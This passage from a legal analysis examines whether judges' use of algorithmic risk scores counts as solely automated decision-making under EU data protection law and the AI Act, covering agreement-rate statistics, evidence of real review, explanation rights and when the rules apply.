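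The CJEU's passages on legal challenges may help defendants most. The authorities must ensure that a passenger can understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to go to court. The court must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs work. The passenger must be able to examine them too, unless state security is at risk. The CJEU based this partly on an earlier case that did not concern passenger data, so the principle applies beyond air travel. A defence lawyer could fairly argue that an appeal court cannot review a detention order that depends on a score if no one will disclose how the tool calculated the score.

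The defendant must also know that there was a score. *Ligue des droits humains* seems to require notification when there is a positive match, according to the commentary *A Directive altered beyond recognition*.

### Two courts with the same agreement rate

A tool's agreement rate, the share of cases in which people follow its recommendations, proves little about whether their review is real, though critics often cite it. For example, an external audit described by the EDPS found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, which assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases.

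Suppose a tool flags 300 of 1,000 defendants as high risk. Judges detain 285 of those 300, and 35 of the other 700. They agree with the tool in 950 cases (285 detentions and 665 releases), or 95%.

Suppose two courts produce these figures. Comparable judges who had not seen the score would agree with the tool in 93% of cases in one court and 70% in the other. To keep the comparison simple, suppose also that judges detain 320 people in total with or without the score.

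| | Both courts, with the score | 93% court, without it | 70% court, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged defendants detained, out of 300 | 285 | 275 | 160 |
| Other defendants detained, out of 700 | 35 | 45 | 160 |
| Cases in which judges agree with the tool | 950 | 930 | 700 |

A judge either detains or releases, so each outcome the score changes turns a disagreement into an agreement, or the reverse. In the 93% court, agreement rises from 930 cases to 950, so the score changed at least 20 outcomes. In the 70% court, it rises from 700 to 950, so the score changed at least 250.

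These are minimums because the score may also lead some judges to decide against it. If it brought 60 decisions into line and moved 40 out of line, agreement would rise by only 20, although 100 people had a different outcome. There is also a maximum, because wherever the score changed the outcome, the judge disagreed with it either when deciding with it or when deciding without it. In the 93% court, judges disagree with the score in 50 cases when they see it and in 70 when they don't, so it changed at most 120 outcomes. The maximum for the 70% court is 350. Both courts report 95% agreement, but the score changed 20 to 120 outcomes in the 93% court and 250 to 350 in the 70% court.

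The agreement rate can't distinguish the courts because it doesn't show what judges would have done without the score. Even judges who chose their 320 detainees at random would agree with this tool in about 57% of cases.

The overall agreement rate also doesn't show how judges treat people with high scores. A court that detained all 300 flagged defendants and 50 of the others would agree with the tool in 95% of cases too, but it would release none of the defendants the tool flagged. A court administrator should therefore report the agreement rate for flagged defendants separately.

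In both courts, judges detain 95% of flagged defendants, which looks like the "almost all cases" of SCHUFA. But the score explains much of that rate only in the 70% court. A lawyer who argues that the score itself was a decision therefore needs both the 95% rate and the comparison.

The comparison measures the score's influence much better than the judge's. Judges in the 93% court might have stopped reading most files once they had the tool, and the results would hardly have changed because the files usually support the same decision as the score. Judges in the 70% court might have thought hard about every case and found the score persuasive. The 50 departures are better evidence of what the judges contributed, especially if the judges relied on facts that the tool did not have.

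### Finding out what judges would have done

The most reliable method is to withhold the score at random, as Dane County did, but a court needs enough cases. If judges decide 500 cases with the score and 500 without it, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so the court could easily miss a gap between 93% and 95% but would almost certainly detect one between 70% and 95%.

Withholding a tool's recommendations from some reviewers can also show whether reviewers notice that the tool is unfair. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which some of 1,400 hiring and lending professionals saw an AI system's recommendations and others did not. The professionals were no more inclined to follow a version of the system that reduced bias than one that did not.

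Judges may object that chance should not decide whose file includes a score. That objection is weaker while nobody knows whether the score improves decisions. The trial could also underestimate the tool's influence, because judges who have used it for years may have learned to assess cases in line with its scores, even when they can't see them.

If a court won't withhold scores, researchers can compare cases just above and just below a cut-off, as was done with Virginia's sentencing scores. The result is weak evidence about people whose scores are far from the cut-off. The method also fails if the officer filling in the form can change an answer to move someone across the cut-off, because the people on either side are then no longer alike.

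A court can also ask judges to record a provisional decision before they see the score. The judge reads the file, hears the parties and writes down, for example, "release", then opens the score and makes the final order. The Dutch draft calls a version of this "cognitive forcing" and suggests it as a test of whether reviewers have enough room for their own judgement. Only this method, of those described here, can show that a score changed a particular defendant's outcome. It could also work when a judge uses a language model, if the judge records the result before asking for a draft.

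Asking judges to record a view before they see the score may change their view. Some judges will stick to their first answer to look consistent, and others will put little effort into it because they know the score is coming. Someone also has to remove the score from any report the judge reads beforehand.

An organisation can plant errors to test what the judge, rather than the score, contributes to a decision. Airport scanning software sometimes projects images of fictional weapons onto X-rays of luggage, then tells the screener whether they caught them. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests introducing misleading data or results to see whether reviewers object. A court can't falsify a real defendant's score, but it could give judges twenty old files in a training session, two of which contain scores based on another person's conviction, and count how many judges notice. This would show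 whether judges can catch such errors, but not whether they do when busy with real cases.

The EDPS checklist includes recording and analysing every override, but the Dutch authority warns that monitoring reviewers can make them less willing to question the algorithm. This risk is greater with judges, who might reasonably see a personal override rate as pressure from the administration. Publishing figures only for the whole court would reduce that pressure but would also hide a judge who never departs from the score. Since 2019, French law has made it an offence to reuse judges' names from published rulings to analyse or compare their practice, so a defence lawyer could not lawfully compile a record of a judge's overrides from those rulings.

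No particular override rate is clearly good. A very low rate raises the suspicion that review is nominal. But the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) regards a system that needs frequent human correction as defective and unfit for use, so a high rate may mean that the judges are diligent but the court should not have adopted the tool.

### What one defendant can prove

Even excellent statistics may not be enough to show that the score changed a particular defendant's outcome. In the 70% court, judges detained 285 flagged defendants with the score and would have detained 160 without it. The score therefore caused at least 125 of the detentions, and at most 140, since only 140 flagged defendants would have gone free without it. If one of the 285 challenges his detention, the chance that the score made the difference is between 44% and 49%. He can't show from the figures alone that the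 score probably changed his outcome, even though it changed at least a quarter of all outcomes in that court. In the 93% court, the chance is between 4% and 9%.

A person challenging a detention order has to add evidence from his own case. The strongest evidence is probably a mistake that passed from the score into the order. If the tool counted someone else's conviction, and the judge cites that conviction as a reason for detention even though the file shows the error, the judge can't have compared the score with the file carefully. Computer logs may also show that the judge opened the score but not the file, or signed the order a minute after the score arrived. These logs need careful reading, because the judge may have worked from a paper copy.

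The defendant rarely controls this evidence, so the outcome may depend on who must keep it. Both EU laws make the controller responsible for showing that it complies with the basic principles of data protection. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has taken the same approach to the automated selection of people for checks by the tax administration, the Belastingdienst. According to the Belastingdienst's summary of the criticism, meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or the Belastingdienst could not yet show that it did. The authority asked it for a plan to test its selection tools by 1 December 2025.

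An appeal court can't simply copy this approach, because a judge, unlike a tax official, doesn't have to account to a regulator for each decision. But it could ask the court administration for records that don't reveal the judge's private deliberations, such as the day's list, when the judge received the score and a copy of what appeared on the screen. If the defendant has shown an unusual pattern or a copied error and the administration kept no records, it seems fair to stop presuming that the review was real. The usual remedy would be a new hearing before another judge, preferably one who reads the file first.

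### Do written reasons show influence?

The judge's stated reasons are the evidence a defendant is most likely to have, but they may be true and legally sufficient without being what led the judge to the decision.

Some reasons are still much more informative than others. "The defendant has a serious record and a high risk of reoffending" could appear in almost any order, and it may only repeat the tool's inputs. An order is more informative if the judge writes that the defendant's sister has offered him a room, that this would normally justify release, but that he left the same address twice last year. The judge has then considered a fact in favour of release that the tool did not have, and explained why it was not enough. This makes it hard to call the review nominal, although it doesn't prove that the score played no part, since a judge who saw a low score might have given the sister's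 offer more credit.

A lawyer can also compare several of a judge's orders to test whether a stated reason affects outcomes, which a single order can't show. Suppose a judge detains a man with a high score and cites his unstable housing. If the same judge regularly releases people with low scores and equally unstable housing, housing probably didn't decide the case. The comparison is only fair if the defendants are otherwise similar, and a few orders could differ by chance.

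The Dutch expectation that reviewers justify accepting a score would make real review easier to tell from nominal review. A judge who had to write why the score was reliable for this defendant, and what would have led to release, would give an appeal court specific reasons to check. But judges might respond with stock phrases, particularly if they are short of time and a language model can supply the wording. A short note the judge made before opening the score would be more convincing than a polished explanation written afterwards, even if courts disclosed the note only to the judges hearing an appeal.

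## What protects the person if the decision is not solely automated?

Suppose an appeal court finds that the judge read the whole file, seriously considered release and gave the "high" score only limited weight, so neither the detention order nor the score was a solely automated decision. The defendant can then no longer rely on the ban on such decisions or on the safeguards attached to it. He still has the ordinary rules on personal data and the right to a fair trial. Parts of the EU's AI Act should help him too, though mostly not until December 2027 or later. His main difficulty will be finding anyone except another judge to enforce these rules.

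| Protection under data protection law | Civil case (GDPR) | Criminal case (Law Enforcement Directive) |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on the decision unless an exception applies | Lost | Lost |
| Right to human intervention afterwards | Lost | Lost |
| Explanation of the logic behind the score | Lost, at least in Austria | Not in the right of access |
| Access to the data and correction of errors | Kept | Kept, but national criminal procedure may govern it |
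| Right to object to the processing | Kept, with wide exceptions | Never existed |
| Impact assessment | Kept | Kept if the risk is high |
| Ban on discriminatory profiling | No separate ban | Kept |

### What an explanation has to contain

A defendant whose judge really reviewed the case has little need for human intervention afterwards, so losing the right to it matters less than losing the right to an explanation. The CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settles what explanation a person can demand when that right applies.

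A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract for 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. But the score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit, which could hardly explain the refusal. An expert appointed by the administrative court in Vienna thought she should receive her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also thought she should get a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check whether the explanation was true.

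The Court of Justice held that the agency had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data in a way she could understand, and that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would do that. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. A youth welfare office could similarly tell a father that his risk score would have been "moderate" with one missed appointment instead of two. If he had been in hospital on one of those days, he could use that information to challenge the score.

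A company that regards the information as a trade secret must still give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian provision that generally put business secrets first was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. According to the commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), this is only a first step, because consumers still can't get the protected information directly.

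### Does the explanation depend on the word "solely"?

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to know whether automated decision-making under Article 22 exists and, "at least in those cases", to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved". The words "at least" could mean that people are sometimes entitled to an explanation of other profiling too, or they could be meant only to encourage controllers to explain more than they must. The CJEU did not have to choose between these readings, because the questions in CK's case concerned automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22(1).

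Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, has adopted the narrower reading. Its ruling of 11 June 2026, about the man whose score a mail-order company had looked up, rests on settled case law that the right applies only if there is an automated decision within the meaning of Article 22. The court refers back to its fuller reasoning of December 2025 and does not discuss the words "at least" in this ruling. The man first asked for information in April 2021 and still had no final answer five years later.

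The Austrian reading is plausible, since "those cases" are plainly the ones in Article 22, but it has an awkward result for courts. If a score played the determining role in a family judge's decision, the parent could use SCHUFA to claim an explanation from the office that produced the score. A parent whose judge weighed the score more carefully, giving it some weight but not decisive weight, gets no explanation under this article, even though the score still counted against them.

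The parent can still see the data. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU distinguished the right to an explanation from the right to check whether one's data are correct. The right to check comes from the opening sentence of Article 15(1) and doesn't depend on how a decision was made. It also covers a profile the controller generated. The parent can therefore obtain the score and the facts the tool used, though not the weights, and discover that one of those facts concerns somebody else.

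A criminal defendant has a similar right of access under Article 14 of the Law Enforcement Directive, but Article 18 lets member states apply national criminal procedure to that right when the data are in a case file. The Council of the European Union's *Council position and findings on the evaluation and review* (2025) acknowledges that the overlap between the two sets of rules can delay people in using their rights or deter them from doing so. For a defendant in detention, asking to see the case file will often be the better choice.

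### Accuracy, fairness and impact assessment

Both EU laws require accurate data, even when a decision is not solely automated. This helps a defendant challenge incorrect inputs, such as a conviction that belongs to someone else. It is little help in challenging the score itself, because a statement that someone is 60% likely to reoffend doesn't become false if he never offends again. The defendant could still challenge the tool as a whole. If only 30 of every 100 people rated at 60% went on to reoffend, the tool would systematically overestimate risk, and he could argue that using it was neither accurate nor fair. He would need a validation study to prove this, and data protection law gives him no clear right to one.

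The Directive also requires authorities to distinguish, as far as possible, between data based on facts and data based on personal assessments. A single score from a tool like OASys does not show this distinction, so the judge should also be able to see which answers come from the criminal record and which come from the probation officer's opinion of the offender's attitudes.

Article 35(3)(a) of the GDPR requires an impact assessment when a controller systematically and extensively evaluates people by automated means and bases decisions with legal effects on the evaluation. The provision doesn't contain the word "solely", so the duty applies even if a judge conscientiously reviews every score. Under the Directive, the test is whether the processing is likely to create a high risk, particularly if it uses new technologies. The Council of the European Union reports that some authorities find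 this risk difficult to assess, and it wants a clearer definition of "new technologies". Old methods can create a high risk too, so the age of a prison service's points system from the 1990s would be a poor excuse for not doing an assessment.

An impact assessment protects defendants as a group if it leads the authority to fix or abandon a bad tool, but an individual defendant has no general right to read the assessment.

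### Who can supervise a court?

Article 55(3) of the GDPR and Article 45(2) of the Directive bar data protection authorities from supervising courts "acting in their judicial capacity". The leading case on this phrase is the CJEU's *X, Z v Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2022). After a hearing at the Dutch Council of State in October 2018, a lawyer noticed that a journalist had documents from his client's case, which included the client's national identification number. The court routinely lent such papers to the press for the day. The lawyer and his client asked the Dutch data protection authority to act, but it replied that it had no power to do so.

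The Court of Justice agreed with the authority. Besides deciding cases, judicial capacity includes any processing in the course of judicial activity where outside supervision could influence judges' independence or their decisions, even indirectly. If lending papers to a journalist qualifies, a judge's use of a risk score certainly does. A court's choice of scoring tool probably does too, because an authority that could forbid the tool would affect what judges see before they decide.

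The same judgment makes clear that the GDPR still binds courts. The legislature excluded only external supervision. Under recital 20, it should be possible to give that task to bodies within the judiciary, but states are not obliged to do so. The client argued that the exclusion was invalid for that reason, and he lost.

The Dutch substitute was not very independent. The data protection authority passed the complaints to a committee that advises the administrative courts, and the committee passed them to the president of the division that had lent out the papers. The president treated them as complaints about a letter he had written himself. He consulted the committee, which is chaired by Daalder, who reports also being a member of that division. The complaints did lead the president to publish a new policy on access to court documents. But a defendant who complains that a judge accepted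 a score without scrutiny will want someone outside the judge's own court to decide the complaint.

That leaves the ordinary courts to rule on whether a decision was solely automated:

- An appeal court can decide the point when it reviews the order.
- Another national court may be able to decide it if the person sues the court as controller, though many legal systems won't let a litigant reopen a final judgment in this way.
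- The Court of Justice can interpret "solely" if a national court asks it to, but as it repeated in the Dutch case, only the national court can find the facts.
- A data protection authority can rule on a score that a prison or probation service has produced, though not on the judge's order.

An appeal has an advantage over the other protections when the court can rehear the whole case, because it doesn't need to find out how the first judge used the score. It can consider detention afresh and replace the order. This protects the defendant only if the appeal judges actually reconsider the case, and they usually have the same score. Where an appeal is limited to points of law, the defendant has to show that the reasons were inadequate or that the procedure was unfair.

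### The right to a fair trial

The right to a fair trial in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 47 of the EU Charter applies whether or not a decision was automated. The defendant must be able to comment on the evidence against him, and the court must give reasons. For detention before trial, the European Court of Human Rights does not accept abstract or stereotyped reasons. An order that gives no reason beyond a "high" risk rating would be vulnerable on this ground, even if the judge had considered the case at length.

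A detained suspect can also use Article 7 of Directive 2012/13/EU, which entitles him or his lawyer to the case documents essential for challenging the detention. A score report that the prosecution relies on should be among them. Whether the tool's weights or validation study are included is less clear, because the directive covers documents "related to the specific case" and these describe the tool in general.

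The compromise on trade secrets in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* doesn't transfer easily to criminal courts. It lets a judge study a credit agency's formula privately and decide how much of it a customer may see, which is tolerable in a credit dispute. If a criminal judge studied the secret weights of a risk score and then relied on the score, the judge would know something about the evidence that the defence could not contest. It would be better to let defence lawyers see the weights under a duty of confidentiality, or to exclude the score.

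Even so, secrecy does not automatically make a trial unfair, because the European Court of Human Rights looks at the proceedings as a whole. In *Al-Khawaja and Tahery v United Kingdom* (2011), which concerned witnesses the defence could not question, the Court asked whether the untested statement was the "sole or decisive" evidence for the conviction and whether other safeguards made up for the disadvantage. A government could defend a secret risk score in the same way by pointing to the other evidence, much as it does under Article 22. But the defendant could reply that the score was decisive even if it was not the sole basis for the decision. The case was about proof of guilt, however, and may not apply directly to bail or sentencing.

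### The AI Act covers tools that only assist

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a tool can be "high-risk" even if a human makes every decision. Most of the Act's duties concern high-risk systems, many of which are listed in Annex III. The entry for courts covers systems intended to assist a judicial authority in "researching and interpreting facts and the law" and in applying the law to the facts. The entry for law enforcement covers certain tools that assess the risk of offending or reoffending, and it applies to authorities that carry out criminal penalties, such as prison services.

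Under Recital 61, which explains the entry for courts, AI may support judges but not replace them, and "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". The recital also excludes purely administrative uses, such as removing names from judgments. A lawyer could cite it against a judge who signs whatever the score suggests, but a recital only helps to interpret the articles. No article of the Act prohibits automated judgments in general.

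Some scoring tools may fall outside the Act because they don't meet its definition of AI. The definition covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and recital 12 excludes systems based on rules that only humans have defined. The developer of a scorecard that adds up points for nine facts could claim this exclusion. The claim is weaker if the developer derived the points statistically from past cases, because the rules came at least partly from the data.

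Article 6(3) also exempts a listed system from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only performs a "preparatory task" and doesn't materially influence the decision. Software that sorts a case file by date would probably qualify. But a system that profiles people is always high-risk, so a risk score can't be exempt, no matter how little weight the judge gives it. Software that summarizes the evidence on whether a defendant will flee probably evaluates him too, so the same rule would apply.

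The developer decides whether the exception applies, without prior review by an authority. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier criticise this as a gap in protection, because people may rely too heavily on a system that is only meant to support them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, kept the developer's duties to document the assessment and register the system, but shortened the registration form. The Commission has also issued draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (Paul, Weiss).

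Judges' use of general chatbots complicates matters further because the developers did not intend them for courts. Under Article 25, an organisation takes on the developer's duties if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. A court that officially adopted a general chatbot to interpret evidence might therefore have to meet requirements that it lacks the technical means to meet.

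### Human oversight and automation bias

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be enabled to interpret the system's output correctly, to disregard or override it, and to "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

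Laux and Ruschemeier believe that this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt that it assigns the duty correctly. The developer controls the screen and the instructions, while the deployer controls the workload, which also affects how much people rely on a machine. Yet only the article on developers' duties mentions automation bias. They also fear that developers will treat a written warning as sufficient. An on-screen reminder not to over-rely on the score would do little for a judge with forty cases that morning.

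Proving a breach would be hard, especially when a court made the decision, because one decision rarely shows that the person making it was biased, and there is no correct answer outside the legal process to compare a judgment with. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of oversight, including how quickly people made their decisions.

Other duties of deployers also apply when a human decides. A public body must assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before using it. It must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system that makes decisions about them "or assists" in making them. For law enforcement, the notice rules of the Law Enforcement Directive apply instead. Since July 2026, the European Union has allowed deployers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly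 necessary to detect and correct bias. Testing for bias in this way is voluntary, but it could produce the evidence a defendant needs to prove discriminatory profiling.

National market surveillance authorities enforce these duties. For tools used in courts and law enforcement, they will often be the data protection authorities. They may inspect the tool but must not interfere with judges acting in their judicial capacity. An authority could therefore find that a tool gives judges misleading information about its accuracy, even though data protection law might not let it examine that information once a court was using the tool. It could not say whether a particular judge had followed the score blindly.

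### The explanation under Article 86

Article 86 of the AI Act is the nearest replacement for the explanation a person loses under the GDPR. It applies when a deployer makes a decision "on the basis of" the output of a listed high-risk system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, this includes decisions with a human in the loop. The person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

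Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the defendant would learn how the tool turned his data into a "high" rating, while under Article 86 he learns what the judge did with the rating. A judge who gives full reasons may already have told him this, so Article 86 adds most where judgments are short or don't mention the score.

Article 86 also has a gap much like the one SCHUFA closed in the GDPR. It gives a right against a deployer that takes a decision. If a probation service runs the tool and a court makes the order, the service can say that it decided nothing, and the court can say that it only read a report. The defendant's best reply is that the service used the tool on the court's behalf, which the Annex III entry for courts expressly covers. No court seems to have settled this.

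### A ban that does use the word "solely"

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act prohibits AI systems that assess or predict the risk of a person committing a crime "based solely on the profiling" of that person or on their personality traits. "Solely" here refers to what the prediction is based on, whereas in Article 22 of the GDPR it refers to whether a human took part in the decision. A tool that predicts crime only from someone's debts, address and number of children is therefore prohibited even if a judge carefully reviews its output.

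The ban has an exception for systems that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity. A detective with fingerprints and a witness could use such a system. A human assessment without that factual basis does not qualify for the exception.

The ban's effect on reoffending scores is less clear. On a literal reading, a score calculated entirely from personal data is based solely on profiling, so even a tool that used only past convictions would be unlawful. But Annex III lists reoffending tools that are "not solely" based on profiling as high-risk, which shows that the legislature expected some to remain legal. A government will argue that a score based on convictions falls outside the ban because convictions are objective facts. The defence can answer that the exception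 concerns involvement in a crime, whereas a reoffending score predicts one that hasn't happened. The government's argument is probably stronger for a tool based on the current charge and record than for one that also scores family relationships and attitudes. The Council of the European Union expects complex legal questions about how the AI Act's rules on such risk assessments fit with the Law Enforcement Directive, and has asked for guidance.

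### When the rules apply

The July 2026 amendments delayed most of the duties relevant to courts by sixteen months, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| AI Act rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on predicting crime solely from profiling | 2 February 2025 |
| Measures to support staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
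| Explanation under Article 86 | 2 August 2026, but see below |
| Human oversight, notice to the person and fundamental rights assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| The high-risk duties, for unchanged tools already in use by public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* delays only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But the article that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the delayed sections, so a government can argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk yet. A defendant can reply that Annex III already lists the systems. The government probably has the better argument, since Article 86 applies only to systems that are both listed and high-risk.

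Older tools get even more time. If a tool was lawfully in use before 2 December 2027 and its design does not change significantly, a public authority has until August 2030 to comply. According to the amending regulation, the later deadline covers every unit of the same type and model. A developer could therefore sell an unchanged risk tool to another court in 2028 without first meeting the new requirements. A defendant sentenced that year could have fewer rights than one whose court had bought a newer tool.

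### Does good oversight under the AI Act settle the Article 22 question?

A court administration that followed Articles 14 and 26 would have a well-designed tool and trained judges with authority to override it. It might reasonably think that their decisions could no longer count as solely automated. The EU's data protection authorities gave this view some support in a 2021 joint opinion on the draft AI Act, which Laux and Ruschemeier cite. They wrote that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision.

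Laux and Ruschemeier disagree that complying with the AI Act is enough. The Act governs how developers and deployers organise oversight, whereas SCHUFA requires a court to examine the whole process and ask whether the output determined the result. A judge who is trained, warned about automation bias and free to depart from the score can still let it determine the result.

The text of the law favours their view. Under Article 2(7) of the AI Act, as amended in 2026, the Act does not affect the GDPR or the Law Enforcement Directive, apart from two provisions unrelated to human oversight. Recital 63 adds that classifying a system as high-risk does not mean its use is lawful under other legislation. The joint opinion is also compatible with their view, because it said only that oversight could ensure compliance with the ban.

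Compliance is still relevant evidence. If a court gave judges no training and no way to question the score, it will struggle to show that their review was meaningful. Where a court did everything the AI Act requires, a defendant will need evidence specific to his own case. The Act may help him get it, because high-risk systems must keep automatic logs, which deployers generally have to store for at least six months. Depending on what the system records, these logs could contain evidence of timing that he would otherwise struggle to get.
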